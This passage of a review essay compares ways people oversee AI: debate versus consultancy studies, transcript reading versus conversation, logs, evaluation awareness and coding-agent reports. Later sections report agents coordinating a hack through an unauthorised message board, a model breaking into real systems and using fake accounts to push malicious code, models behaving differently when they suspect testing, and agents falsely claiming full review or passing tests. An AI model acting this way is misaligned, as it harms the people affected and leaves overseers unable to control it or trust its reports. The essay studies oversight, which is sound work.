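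Opening more web pages did not make people more accurate either. The questions were prone to errors that also appear on carelessly written websites. One question was which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot sometimes said Asian elephants. The elephants' test came later but is more famous, and many websites describe it as the first, so a person who searches for confirmation of the chatbot's answer will find it. People who consulted other AI tools did better, and Yazan and colleagues recommend this as a way of checking. However, individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so the people who use several may just be better at such questions.

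### Warmth

Half of the people in that experiment had a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but gave the same facts and links. Warmth didn't significantly affect how often people checked or how accurate they were, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = .030). Accuracy needn't fall by the same amount, because each question had four options and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

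Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that warmth increases overreliance. But the effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, although it narrowly missed significance in that case (p = .057). Warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, which suggests response bias rather than poorer discernment.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a later experiment by the same team, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, found something different. In it, 407 people in Britain read about an invented city that was planning flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks, and participants said whether they approved and how confident they were in the experts. They then questioned an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its tone was either warm or neutral, and with some participants it explained its points through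 their job, studies or hobbies.

The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding warmth alone made it about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and adding the personal examples alone did the same. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. Neither feature detectably changed people's decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, whereas 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it.

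Nobody in that experiment read the assistant's arguments as a fixed text, so the share who changed their decision can't be attributed to conversation. The arguments were opinions about an imaginary project, with no right answer. The two experiments give little reason to think a neutral tone would protect the patient. The plain assistant changed as many decisions as the friendly one, and in the quiz, people with the neutral chatbot checked its answers no more often.

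## Judges who may ask questions compared with judges who read a transcript

In most of the decision tasks, people could have found the right answer with some effort, such as by looking up a car's cargo space. AI safety researchers worry about a harder case, which they call scalable oversight. A person must judge whether an AI is right about something she can't check herself, in a subject where the AI has far more expertise. If the AI is arguing for a wrong answer, she might discover this by questioning it, or she might do just as well reading a transcript.

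Researchers usually model this by asking the judge a question about a short science fiction story that only the experts have read. She must choose between two answers, and everything she learns about the story comes from experts who may be trying to mislead her. Her general knowledge hardly helps, because the stories are fiction and mostly decades old.

### One question, two procedures

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical question. In the story, a ship run by a talking machine has trapped a group of humans, and judges had to say what the ship's main concern was. The right answer was delivering the humans unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who were after them.

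In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers:

1. Each expert makes a case, with quotes from the story. One quotes the machine's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The other quotes the same remark and argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged.
2. The experts read each other's arguments and reply. The first can now point out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and can quote the machine's statement that its masters want to question and examine the humans.
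3. After a few rounds, the judge picks an answer and says how confident she is.

In a consultancy, she deals with one expert:

1. The researchers assign the expert, called the consultant, to the right or the wrong answer at random. The judge doesn't know which.
2. The consultant makes a case, and the judge asks questions for a few rounds.
3. She picks an answer.

A consultant assigned to the bounty hunters can quote the remark about displeased masters and omit the one about examining the humans. Nobody else will mention the omitted remark, so the judge has to ask a question that gets the consultant to reveal it.

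### Reading the debate or joining in

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested both procedures with judges who only read a finished transcript and with judges who could ask questions after each round. All the experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. To make them more persuasive, the researchers had the model write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another copy, acting as a judge, rated most convincing. Software marked every quote that matched the story word for word, so judges knew which quotes were real.

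The main trial produced 953 judgements by 21 people on 47 questions.

| Procedure | Who questions the experts | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, judge only reads | Nobody | 88% |
| Debate, judge takes part | The judge | 88% |
| Consultancy, judge only reads | Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo | 78% (both versions combined) |
| Consultancy, judge takes part | The judge | 78% (both versions combined) |

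Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read (p = 0.001) and when they took part (p = 0.048). Being able to ask the debaters questions made no difference. This surprised the researchers, because judges could have steered the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

Asking questions may have helped judges slightly with consultants. With about 240 judgements in each condition, the p-values correspond to an accuracy of roughly 77% for judges who read a consultancy and 81% for those who asked the questions themselves, if they come from an ordinary two-sided test. This is a rough reconstruction, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

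The experts could write no more than 900 words in total in any condition, so judges who could ask questions didn't receive more argument than those who read a transcript, an advantage most persuasion trials lack. But judges could question the experts only twice. They also had little room to improve on 88%, since people who had read the stories scored 89% on a similar set of questions.

The trial ran in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old. Khan and colleagues, using AI judges, found that the judges' accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did. If the same holds for people, a newer model would be harder to catch when it advises alone.

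### Questioning a human expert

GPT-4-Turbo may also not have been very good at lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) instead used human experts, most of them experienced competitive debaters. The judges could always ask questions and decided for themselves when to stop. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04).

Judges who questioned consultants took an average of 4 rounds, compared with 2.7 for debates, and saw more quotes from the story, but still did worse than judges of debates. Consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. The researchers scored judges on their confidence in the right answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who said 50% without any extra rounds would have scored −1. Judges who questioned a human consultant averaged −1.24, and judges of human debates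 averaged −0.89.

In a second set of sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human experts, and debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. They rejected GPT-4's answer 87% of the time when it was wrong, but accepted it only 74% of the time when it was right.

If half of the human consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. In signal detection terms, that gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of −0.46, compared with about 1.8 and +0.24 for GPT-4. Judges were therefore more inclined to believe the humans and somewhat worse at telling when they were right. GPT-4 gave fewer than half as many new quotes per round, which may have made it look unreliable even when it was honest. Today's chatbots are probably more like the skilled humans in this respect, since Jones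 and colleagues found GPT-5 more convincing than human advisers.

### When two rounds of argument didn't help

The study with the alien ship found no benefit from debate. Freelance writers argued for each answer and then wrote counter-arguments, and 16 judges read both but could not ask questions. Judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with both rounds of argument and 74.8% with only the quotes, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers gave judges more reason to abstain if they were unsure, the arguments still made no significant difference.

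The lack of questions probably isn't the reason, because the judges who read GPT-4-Turbo's debates also couldn't ask any, and they did well. A better explanation is that Parrish and colleagues let their judges look at the story for up to five minutes. Someone who can look up the machine's words has less need for an expert to find them. This suggests that debate helps most when the judge can't check the source.

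### Newer models and real-world facts

The most recent evidence is less favorable to conversation. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked participants about little-known facts in science and technology instead of hidden stories. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. After promising not to look anything up, participants answered once, then either read a finished debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or chatted with a single copy that argued for one of the answers, and then answered again.

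| | Read a debate (92 people) | Questioned a consultant (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

Only the improvement after a debate was statistically significant (p = .028). After talking to the consultant, 41% of people who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, but 44% of those who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. Debate corrected 35% of the people who had been wrong and misled only about 11% of those who had been right. People who had talked to the consultant were no more accurate than before, but their confidence had risen by 16 points.

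In the debate about supersonic flights, one side argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". The other side had already mentioned Concorde, the supersonic passenger jet that entered service in 1976. If a lone consultant had made the first argument, the participant would have had to think of Concorde herself.

The two groups differed in more than whether they read or chatted, so the result doesn't establish that reading is better. One group read both sides and the other heard only one, so the damage could come from the missing opponent rather than the conversation. The debate group also started with a lower score, which left it more room to improve. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The researchers wrote the statements, and no outside specialists checked them.

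Another experiment suggests that conversation added little even without a persuasive AI. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Debate also didn't reliably help weaker AI judges. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop was not statistically significant. Both models already knew many of the facts, so they had less to learn from the debaters than people did.

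### Why the questions added so little

One possible explanation is that judges ask poor questions. Khan and colleagues read every wrong judgement in their main trial and found that in 74% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues reported the same problem in 52% of the mistakes with human consultants. They also described cases in which careful questioning brought out the evidence, so the judge's skill evidently matters.

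Longer questioning may also help judges. When AI judges questioned GPT-4-Turbo consultants for more rounds, up to six, their accuracy rose. Honest consultants also became less persuasive as the questions continued, so part of the change was that judges grew more doubtful of consultants in general. But since accuracy rose, dishonest consultants must have lost more persuasiveness than honest ones.

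However, a good question can still fail. Suppose the judge asks the consultant to quote the passage that mentions bounty hunters. The consultant replies that the story only implies them and quotes the remark about displeased masters again. An honest consultant might have to give a similar reply, because some right answers are only implicit in a story. The judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding a quote or has none to give. She also doesn't know what else is in the story, so she may never think to ask what the masters plan to do with the humans.

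The other explanation is that in a debate, an opponent has already asked the good questions. The opponent has read the story, knows which passage is awkward for the other side and wants to win. That would explain why judges of debates gained nothing from asking their own questions. It also fits their mistakes. The expert with the right answer had chosen poor quotes in 67% of the wrong judgements about debates, and had failed to address a question from the judge in only 5%.

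Research with AI judges suggests that an opponent can help a judge without a long exchange. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another, the critic, say whether it was correct. Where this helped the judge, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. If people respond similarly, an independent objection would help them much more than the rebuttals that follow it.

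The two explanations are compatible, and the second has better support. If an opponent makes the judge's questions unnecessary, questions should help more when there is no opponent. The reconstructed rise from 77% to 81% in consultancies suggests this but is too uncertain to confirm it. Human judges who questioned a consultant still did significantly worse than those who had an opponent to ask the questions for them.

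### Alone with one chatbot

A patient who asks a chatbot about her two drugs is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. She relies on one source that knows more than she does, nobody argues the other side, and she has to ask for anything the source leaves out.

But consultancy exaggerates the danger in some ways. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case, with an expert who is wrong half the time and always tries to win. An ordinary chatbot has no assigned side, and on common questions it is right far more than half the time. So the 40% rate at which consultants fooled judges applies only to the chatbot's wrong answers, which may be few. The patient can also leave the chat and check a leaflet or ask a pharmacist, which the judges could not do.

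A person questioning a chatbot is in one way worse off than the judges in Khan and colleagues' study. The judges knew which quotes were real, while a chatbot may cite no source, or cite one that doesn't support its claim. In a survey of 16 of the judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. When the researchers took the quotes away from AI judges, accuracy fell, because experts with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

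If poor questions are the main problem, the patient can help herself by asking better ones. Instead of "Is this combination safe?", which invites reassurance, she can ask "What harm has this combination caused, and in which patients?" to get the evidence that a one-sided answer would leave out. If the main problem is the lack of an opponent, better questions will help only up to a point. She needs somebody who knows the subject and has a reason to object, such as a pharmacist or a second AI instructed to argue against the first. Asking the same chatbot to argue against itself is easier but less reliable, since it may repeat its mistake.

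None of these studies tested whether a judge does better by chatting with a lone expert or by reading the same expert's one-sided report. The consultancy transcripts came closest, but they still contained another model's questions. A direct test would add a group of judges who read 900 words by the consultant without any questions. If those judges did as well as the ones who asked questions, a lone chatbot would be neither more nor less dangerous than a one-sided report.

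## Judging the AI itself: talking to a model compared with reading its records

A judge in a consultancy cares about the consultant only because she has no other source. A hospital that wants to offer its patients a chatbot, however, has to judge how competent the chatbot itself is and how it will behave when nobody from the hospital is watching. One of the hospital's pharmacists could talk to the chatbot for an hour. She could also read its records, such as transcripts of other people's chats, its answers to thousands of test questions, or logs of what it did during a task.

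### Telling a program from a person

The strongest evidence for talking comes from the Turing test, in which an interrogator has a typed conversation and must decide whether the other party, called the witness, is a human or a machine. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test and had 109 psychology students read and judge 50 each. Half of the witnesses were human. The others were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a simple program from 1966. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the transcripts.

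| Judge | Correct verdicts | Took the best GPT-4 witness for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogators, who asked the questions | 64.8% | 50.9% |
| Students, who read the transcripts | 48.6% | 78% |
| GPT-4, which read the transcripts | 36.4% | 70.9% |

The students called 58.2% of the real people human and, based on their overall score, about 61% of the programs. That gives a d′ of about −0.07, so they could not tell the two apart. The interrogators' score corresponds to a d′ of about 0.76 if they had no bias toward either answer.

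Rathi and colleagues point out that the two groups came from different populations. The interrogators came from social media, whereas the students were earning course credit and read one transcript after another. Boredom could explain part of the gap. But the students did about as well as the interrogators at recognising real people and ELIZA, and did worse only on the GPT models. If boredom had made them careless, they would probably have done worse on the easy cases too.

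The students saw every word of the conversations, so they lacked only the timing of the replies and the chance to follow up their own doubts. That chance could matter a lot, since an interrogator from Leeds can ask about a street in Leeds and recognise an invented answer, but a student in San Diego who reads the exchange can't. Judges who only read GPT-4-Turbo's debates probably had less need to ask questions, because an opponent had already raised the objections.

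The students also did worse on longer transcripts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Interrogators could stop early, and they may have done so when a reply revealed what the witness was. In that case, the shortest transcripts would contain the clearest clues.

All this concerns one narrow skill, and the interrogators, unlike ordinary users, were looking for a machine from the first message. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it. She confided in ELIZA even though she knew it was a program.

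Someone who isn't sure what she is talking to can also ask, which a reader can't do, but asking helps only if the system answers truthfully. In June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in text and speech and in five languages.

### Users and outside readers

Developers can evaluate a chatbot by asking the people who used it or by paying outsiders to read the transcripts. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, compared the two methods on 1,920 short dialogues. Users had acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated its politeness, empathy and other qualities. Outsiders later rated the same dialogues, with three ratings for each. The outsiders' ratings correlated only weakly with the users' (0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match), and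 the outsiders hardly agreed with one another.

Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that reading a dialogue is a poor substitute for taking part in it, but two of their results complicate this. GPT-4 also only read the transcripts, yet its ratings came much closer to the users' ratings (a correlation of 0.58) than the human readers' did, so the transcripts contained information that the human readers had missed. And when the researchers averaged the ratings for each chatbot, the correlation between human readers and users rose to 0.97. However, there were few averages to compare, and the correlation between the two groups' rankings of the chatbots was only 0.61, which was not significant.

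The disagreement persists with newer models. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had people chat with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, then rate how much they liked the dialogue and how closely the AI's style matched their own. Outsiders then tried to give the same ratings as the user. The correlation between outsiders' and users' ratings of liking was 0.14 in emotional conversations and 0.35 in factual ones. Their ratings of style had essentially no positive relationship, with correlations of −0.28 and 0.01, respectively.

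In one chat about taxes, the user began rather formally, the AI replied with "Ah" and "huh", and the user drifted towards its tone. The outsiders rated the match in style 4.33 out of 5 on average, perhaps because they saw the two styles converge. The user rated it 2, and may have felt that only they had adjusted.

This doesn't mean that users scrutinise an AI better than readers do. If a user and a reader disagree about whether the user enjoyed a chat, the user is right, but she can still be wrong about whether the AI told her the truth.

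Readers also judge some qualities more consistently than others. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had 124 people read from a set of 200 dialogues about which film to watch and rate 18 qualities. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the dialogues and not from the raters. If one reader's reliability is r, the average of k readers has a reliability of

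kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the accuracy of the recommendations, r was 0.30, and averaging about five readers raised it to 0.69. For how human the recommender seemed, r was only 0.12, and averaging raised it to 0.41. By this formula, reaching 0.75, the usual mark of good reliability, would take seven readers for accuracy and 22 for humanness.

Müller and colleagues also found a problem that more readers wouldn't fix. Ratings of accuracy, trust, usefulness and satisfaction tended to rise and fall together. They call this a halo effect, meaning that one overall impression influenced most of the answers. A pharmacist who likes a transcript may therefore rate its accuracy highly without checking any doses. The recommenders in these dialogues were people, not AIs, and the researchers had no ratings from the original participants to compare with. So the study measures how consistent readers are but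 not whether they are right.

### Feeling helped and being helped

Researchers can check users' ratings of an AI against results when the task has right answers. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) did this with four models from before ChatGPT. In one task, 350 people worked on a crossword with an AI they could message. In another, 342 people took a quiz with an AI's help on half of the questions. Both groups then rated how helpful the AI had been, from 1 to 5.

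| Model | Crossword: helpfulness | Crossword: letters correct | Quiz: helpfulness | Quiz: answers correct with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 63% | 4.60 | 69% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 47% | 3.84 | 52% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 55% | 3.52 | 48% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 56% | 3.26 | 54% |

Users gave the highest ratings to the model that produced the best results in both tasks, but their ratings of the other three models were a poor guide to performance. TextBabbage came second for helpfulness in the crosswords, but the people who used it got the fewest letters right. Jumbo came last for helpfulness in the quiz but second for accuracy. However, the differences in accuracy among these three models weren't statistically significant, so users may have been ranking models that were about equally useful.

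Users found TextDavinci the most helpful on all five individual crosswords, but it led to significantly more correct letters on only one of them, and on another its users did worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook confident, fluent misinformation for help. When one user asked who had won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered that it was the United States. A crossword offers some protection because a wrong answer often clashes with the words that cross it, but a patient asking about two drugs has no such check.

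Outsiders and users also disagreed about summaries of news articles. Users found TextDavinci's summaries the most helpful, but outsiders judged only 65% of them consistent with the article, compared with 89% of TextBabbage's. This doesn't prove users overlooked mistakes, because they were rating how useful the summaries were as drafts to edit. TextBabbage also copied long passages from the articles, which keeps a summary accurate but doesn't necessarily make it good.

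Lee and colleagues didn't ask outsiders to read the crossword chats and estimate how much the AI had helped. That comparison would have been more useful to the pharmacist, because it would have tested whether readers are less easily impressed than users.

### Interviews that made predictions worse

Employers and universities have long judged people by talking to them, and the evidence on how well this works is discouraging. In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted other students' grades, in some cases after interviewing them, and the interviews made the predictions worse. Some interviewees answered questions at random, and interviewers still formed confident impressions of them.

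Dana and colleagues point to two processes. One is sensemaking, in which an interviewer can fit almost anything the other person says into a coherent picture. The other is dilution, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information, such as a student's earlier grades. People who only watched a random interview were nearly as prone to sensemaking as people who conducted one, so if the pharmacist's chat misleads her, passing the transcript to a colleague may not help much. Participants also said they would rather have a random interview than none.

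A short chat with a chatbot can add little to a thorough record of its accuracy. Suppose one system gets 3% of drug questions wrong and another gets 12% wrong. A pharmacist asks one of them ten questions, and every answer is right. This would happen 74% of the time with the better system (0.97¹⁰) and 28% of the time with the worse one (0.88¹⁰), so she still can't be sure which she has. From a record of 10,000 such questions, she could estimate the worse system's error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. If ten fluent answers persuade her that the record is too harsh, she is letting weak evidence override much stronger evidence.

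The comparison with interviews is only partly right. A student who talks about his hobbies isn't doing coursework, but a chatbot that answers questions about drugs is doing its actual job, so the chat gives her at least a small sample of the work she is judging. She can also ask about cases the record left out. But the comparison does apply if she asks the chatbot whether it is honest, or what it would do if a patient begged it for reassurance.

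### What a model says about itself

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, decided that the company's chatbot system, LaMDA, was sentient, largely because of his conversations with it. LaMDA had told him that it was afraid of being turned off. Google reviewed his claims, rejected them and later dismissed him. When a Washington Post reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said it had told her what she wanted to hear, but it could have done the same with him.

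There is no agreed test for sentience, so the judgment in this episode can't be marked right or wrong. But the episode illustrates a general weakness of asking a model about itself. A language model's training text includes stories about machines that fear death, so the model can produce a sentence about fearing death whether or not anything in the system corresponds to that fear.

A model's account of itself can also conflict with a written record. Many recent models produce a chain of thought, a long stretch of working text, before they answer. Bronson Schoen reads these texts as a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article about a podcast interview with him, reports that some models use the word "illusions" strangely often in their chains of thought. If a user asks in the chat why the model kept writing it, the model replies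 that it never did.

This anecdote is second-hand, and the denial may not be a lie. If the system doesn't pass the earlier chain of thought back to the model with the next message, the model can't access it. Either way, the user gets a false answer that sounds sincere, and only someone with the log can tell that it's false.

### What logs of conduct reveal

Some conduct would be very hard to discover by talking to an AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days investigating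 on site at OpenAI. According to InfoQ's summary of their account, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to work together.

A fresh chat with the same model would normally start with no record of that message board, so even a candid model couldn't describe what 700 other copies had done. An investigator with the records can read the messages in order, see which agent proposed what, and then question a model about particular passages. Some oversight procedures include both reading the records and questioning the model.

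Logs also help people find conduct that appears only some of the time. AISI set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs and did things that affected real people and organisations. Somebody who watched one run chosen at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and somebody who watched five would have had about a 30% chance.

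But a log is useful only if somebody looks in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three cases but missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff noticed the omission only when they were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them that a first scan had picked out, and this review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

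Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person, working 2,000 hours a year, more than 380 years. At this scale, people who "read the records" mostly read what an AI has selected for them. Here the AI was Claude, so any kind of misconduct that Claude tends to overlook could have been missed.

### When a model suspects a test

A chat or a log shows how a model behaved in one situation, but the pharmacist wants to know how it will behave in others. Both are weaker evidence of that if the model acts differently when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains that this ability leaves researchers unable to say whether a model really has the values its developers intended or is only acting as if it does because it is being watched.

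This can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each misbehave in 5% of real tasks but never in a task they recognise as a test. The first recognises 40% of tests and the second 90%. Testers will see misconduct in 3% of tests of the first model and 0.5% of tests of the second. The second will look six times safer, although patients would encounter misconduct at the same rate from both.

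Anthropic has tried to measure the problem in Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined transcripts of automated tests using tools that partly reveal the model's internal state. A judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much the choices changed or in which direction.

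A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it thinks nothing is at stake. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, Claude was working under instructions that described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

Experts can read the same records and disagree about why a model behaved as it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during an exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI tested them, but the two organisations disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models realised they were being evaluated.

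This problem probably affects conversations more than some kinds of record. A stranger who asks a chatbot about its values, or invents a patient with an unusually tidy dilemma, gives it plenty of hints that it is being tested. Records of formal tests contain similar hints. Logs of ordinary use should contain fewer, because most of the people in them were asking about tablets they actually took. The hospital could learn a lot from these logs if it can get them with the patients' consent, though they will include few of the rare emergencies that worry it most.

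### Records that are getting harder to read

The advantage of records may be shrinking. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026 the institute warned that some of the most useful monitoring methods could degrade as AI develops. By December it was reporting, from its own tests of unreleased models, that several of the properties these methods depend on were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

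One such method has a second AI review an agent's actions together with its chain of thought. This works best if the words in the chain of thought mean what they seem to mean. Schoen estimates that the odd words he often sees, such as "illusions" and "marinade", have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time. The rest of the time, he can't tell what they mean. An investigator who can't follow the reasoning can still see which accounts an agent opened and which files it changed, but will find it harder to tell whether it did so by mistake or on purpose.

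## What the evidence implies for tools that people use to oversee AI

Software developers oversee AI agents every day, both by talking to them and by reading records of their work. When a coding agent finishes a task, it writes a summary in the chat, and the developer can ask what it did and why. She can also read the diff, which shows every line of code it changed, and the log, where the software around the agent records the files it opened and the commands it ran.

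### What reviewers read

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. While 56% said they inspected diffs, only 20% said they logged or audited the agent's actions. Some actions, such as reading a file of passwords or deleting data, leave no trace in the code.

Coding agents often ask for permission before actions such as running destructive commands, but 64% of the developers surveyed often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to do this as the others (61%, compared with 67%). Those who specifically inspected diffs were more careful with some actions, including destructive commands. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy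 problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The sample wasn't representative and the developers reported their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews with 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched an agent's actions or reasoning as it worked. When reviewing the result, some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Talking to the agent also gave developers more to read, because each time they asked for a fix, they felt they had to review the code again in case the agent might have changed something else.

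### What agents report about their own work

An agent's summary can be badly wrong about how much work the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security flaws, and asked each agent to report the scope of its review. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed full coverage, and in another 28% it did not mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

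These agents had already been asked to describe their coverage, so asking "Did you check everything?" afterwards might not have helped much. A reviewer with the log could find out by checking which files' contents appear in it.

False claims are also common in everyday use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions. They also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. One user asked how the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, and the agent listed the files and counted ten. Resolving a problem took a median of three further turns from the user and about six minutes of the agent's time. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and nearly 13 minutes, because some cases took much longer.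 Since the researchers selected cases in which the agent had backed down, these results don't show how often a challenge works.

Comparing the summary with the agent's plan is a poor substitute for reading the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared all three in sessions from the same collection. On average, agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than the log. The summary and the plan may therefore agree even though the agent did something else.

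The study also reports that summaries refer to only about one action in eleven, but this is largely because the summaries are much shorter than the logs. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, and the median summary contained four claims while the median log had 59 actions, so even a perfectly accurate summary of that length would cover only about 7% of the actions. The false claims are more worrying. One summary included the claim that all tests had passed, when the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

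### System cards and safety cases

A log covers one task, so to judge the model more generally, people can read its system card, in which the developer reports its tests. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion. In one card, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviour in its coding traffic.

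A reviewer who has read a model's card knows what to look for before opening the chat. Outsiders can also compare one model's card with another's. But the developer chooses the tests and writes the card, and the results may make the model look better than it is if it picked up signs that it was being tested.

A safety case argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. A safety case can look thorough and still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Someone reviewing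 a safety case for an AI needs to question the people who prepared the case and see the evidence behind each step.

### Links to sources and expressions of doubt

Links to sources have produced some of the most encouraging results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which people answered factual questions with an AI's help. When the AI explained its answers, people were more likely to accept them, whether right or wrong, and less likely to ask follow-up questions. Clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), encouraged reliance on right ones. Sources therefore seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations seem mainly to have increased trust, much as they did in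 He and colleagues' loan study.

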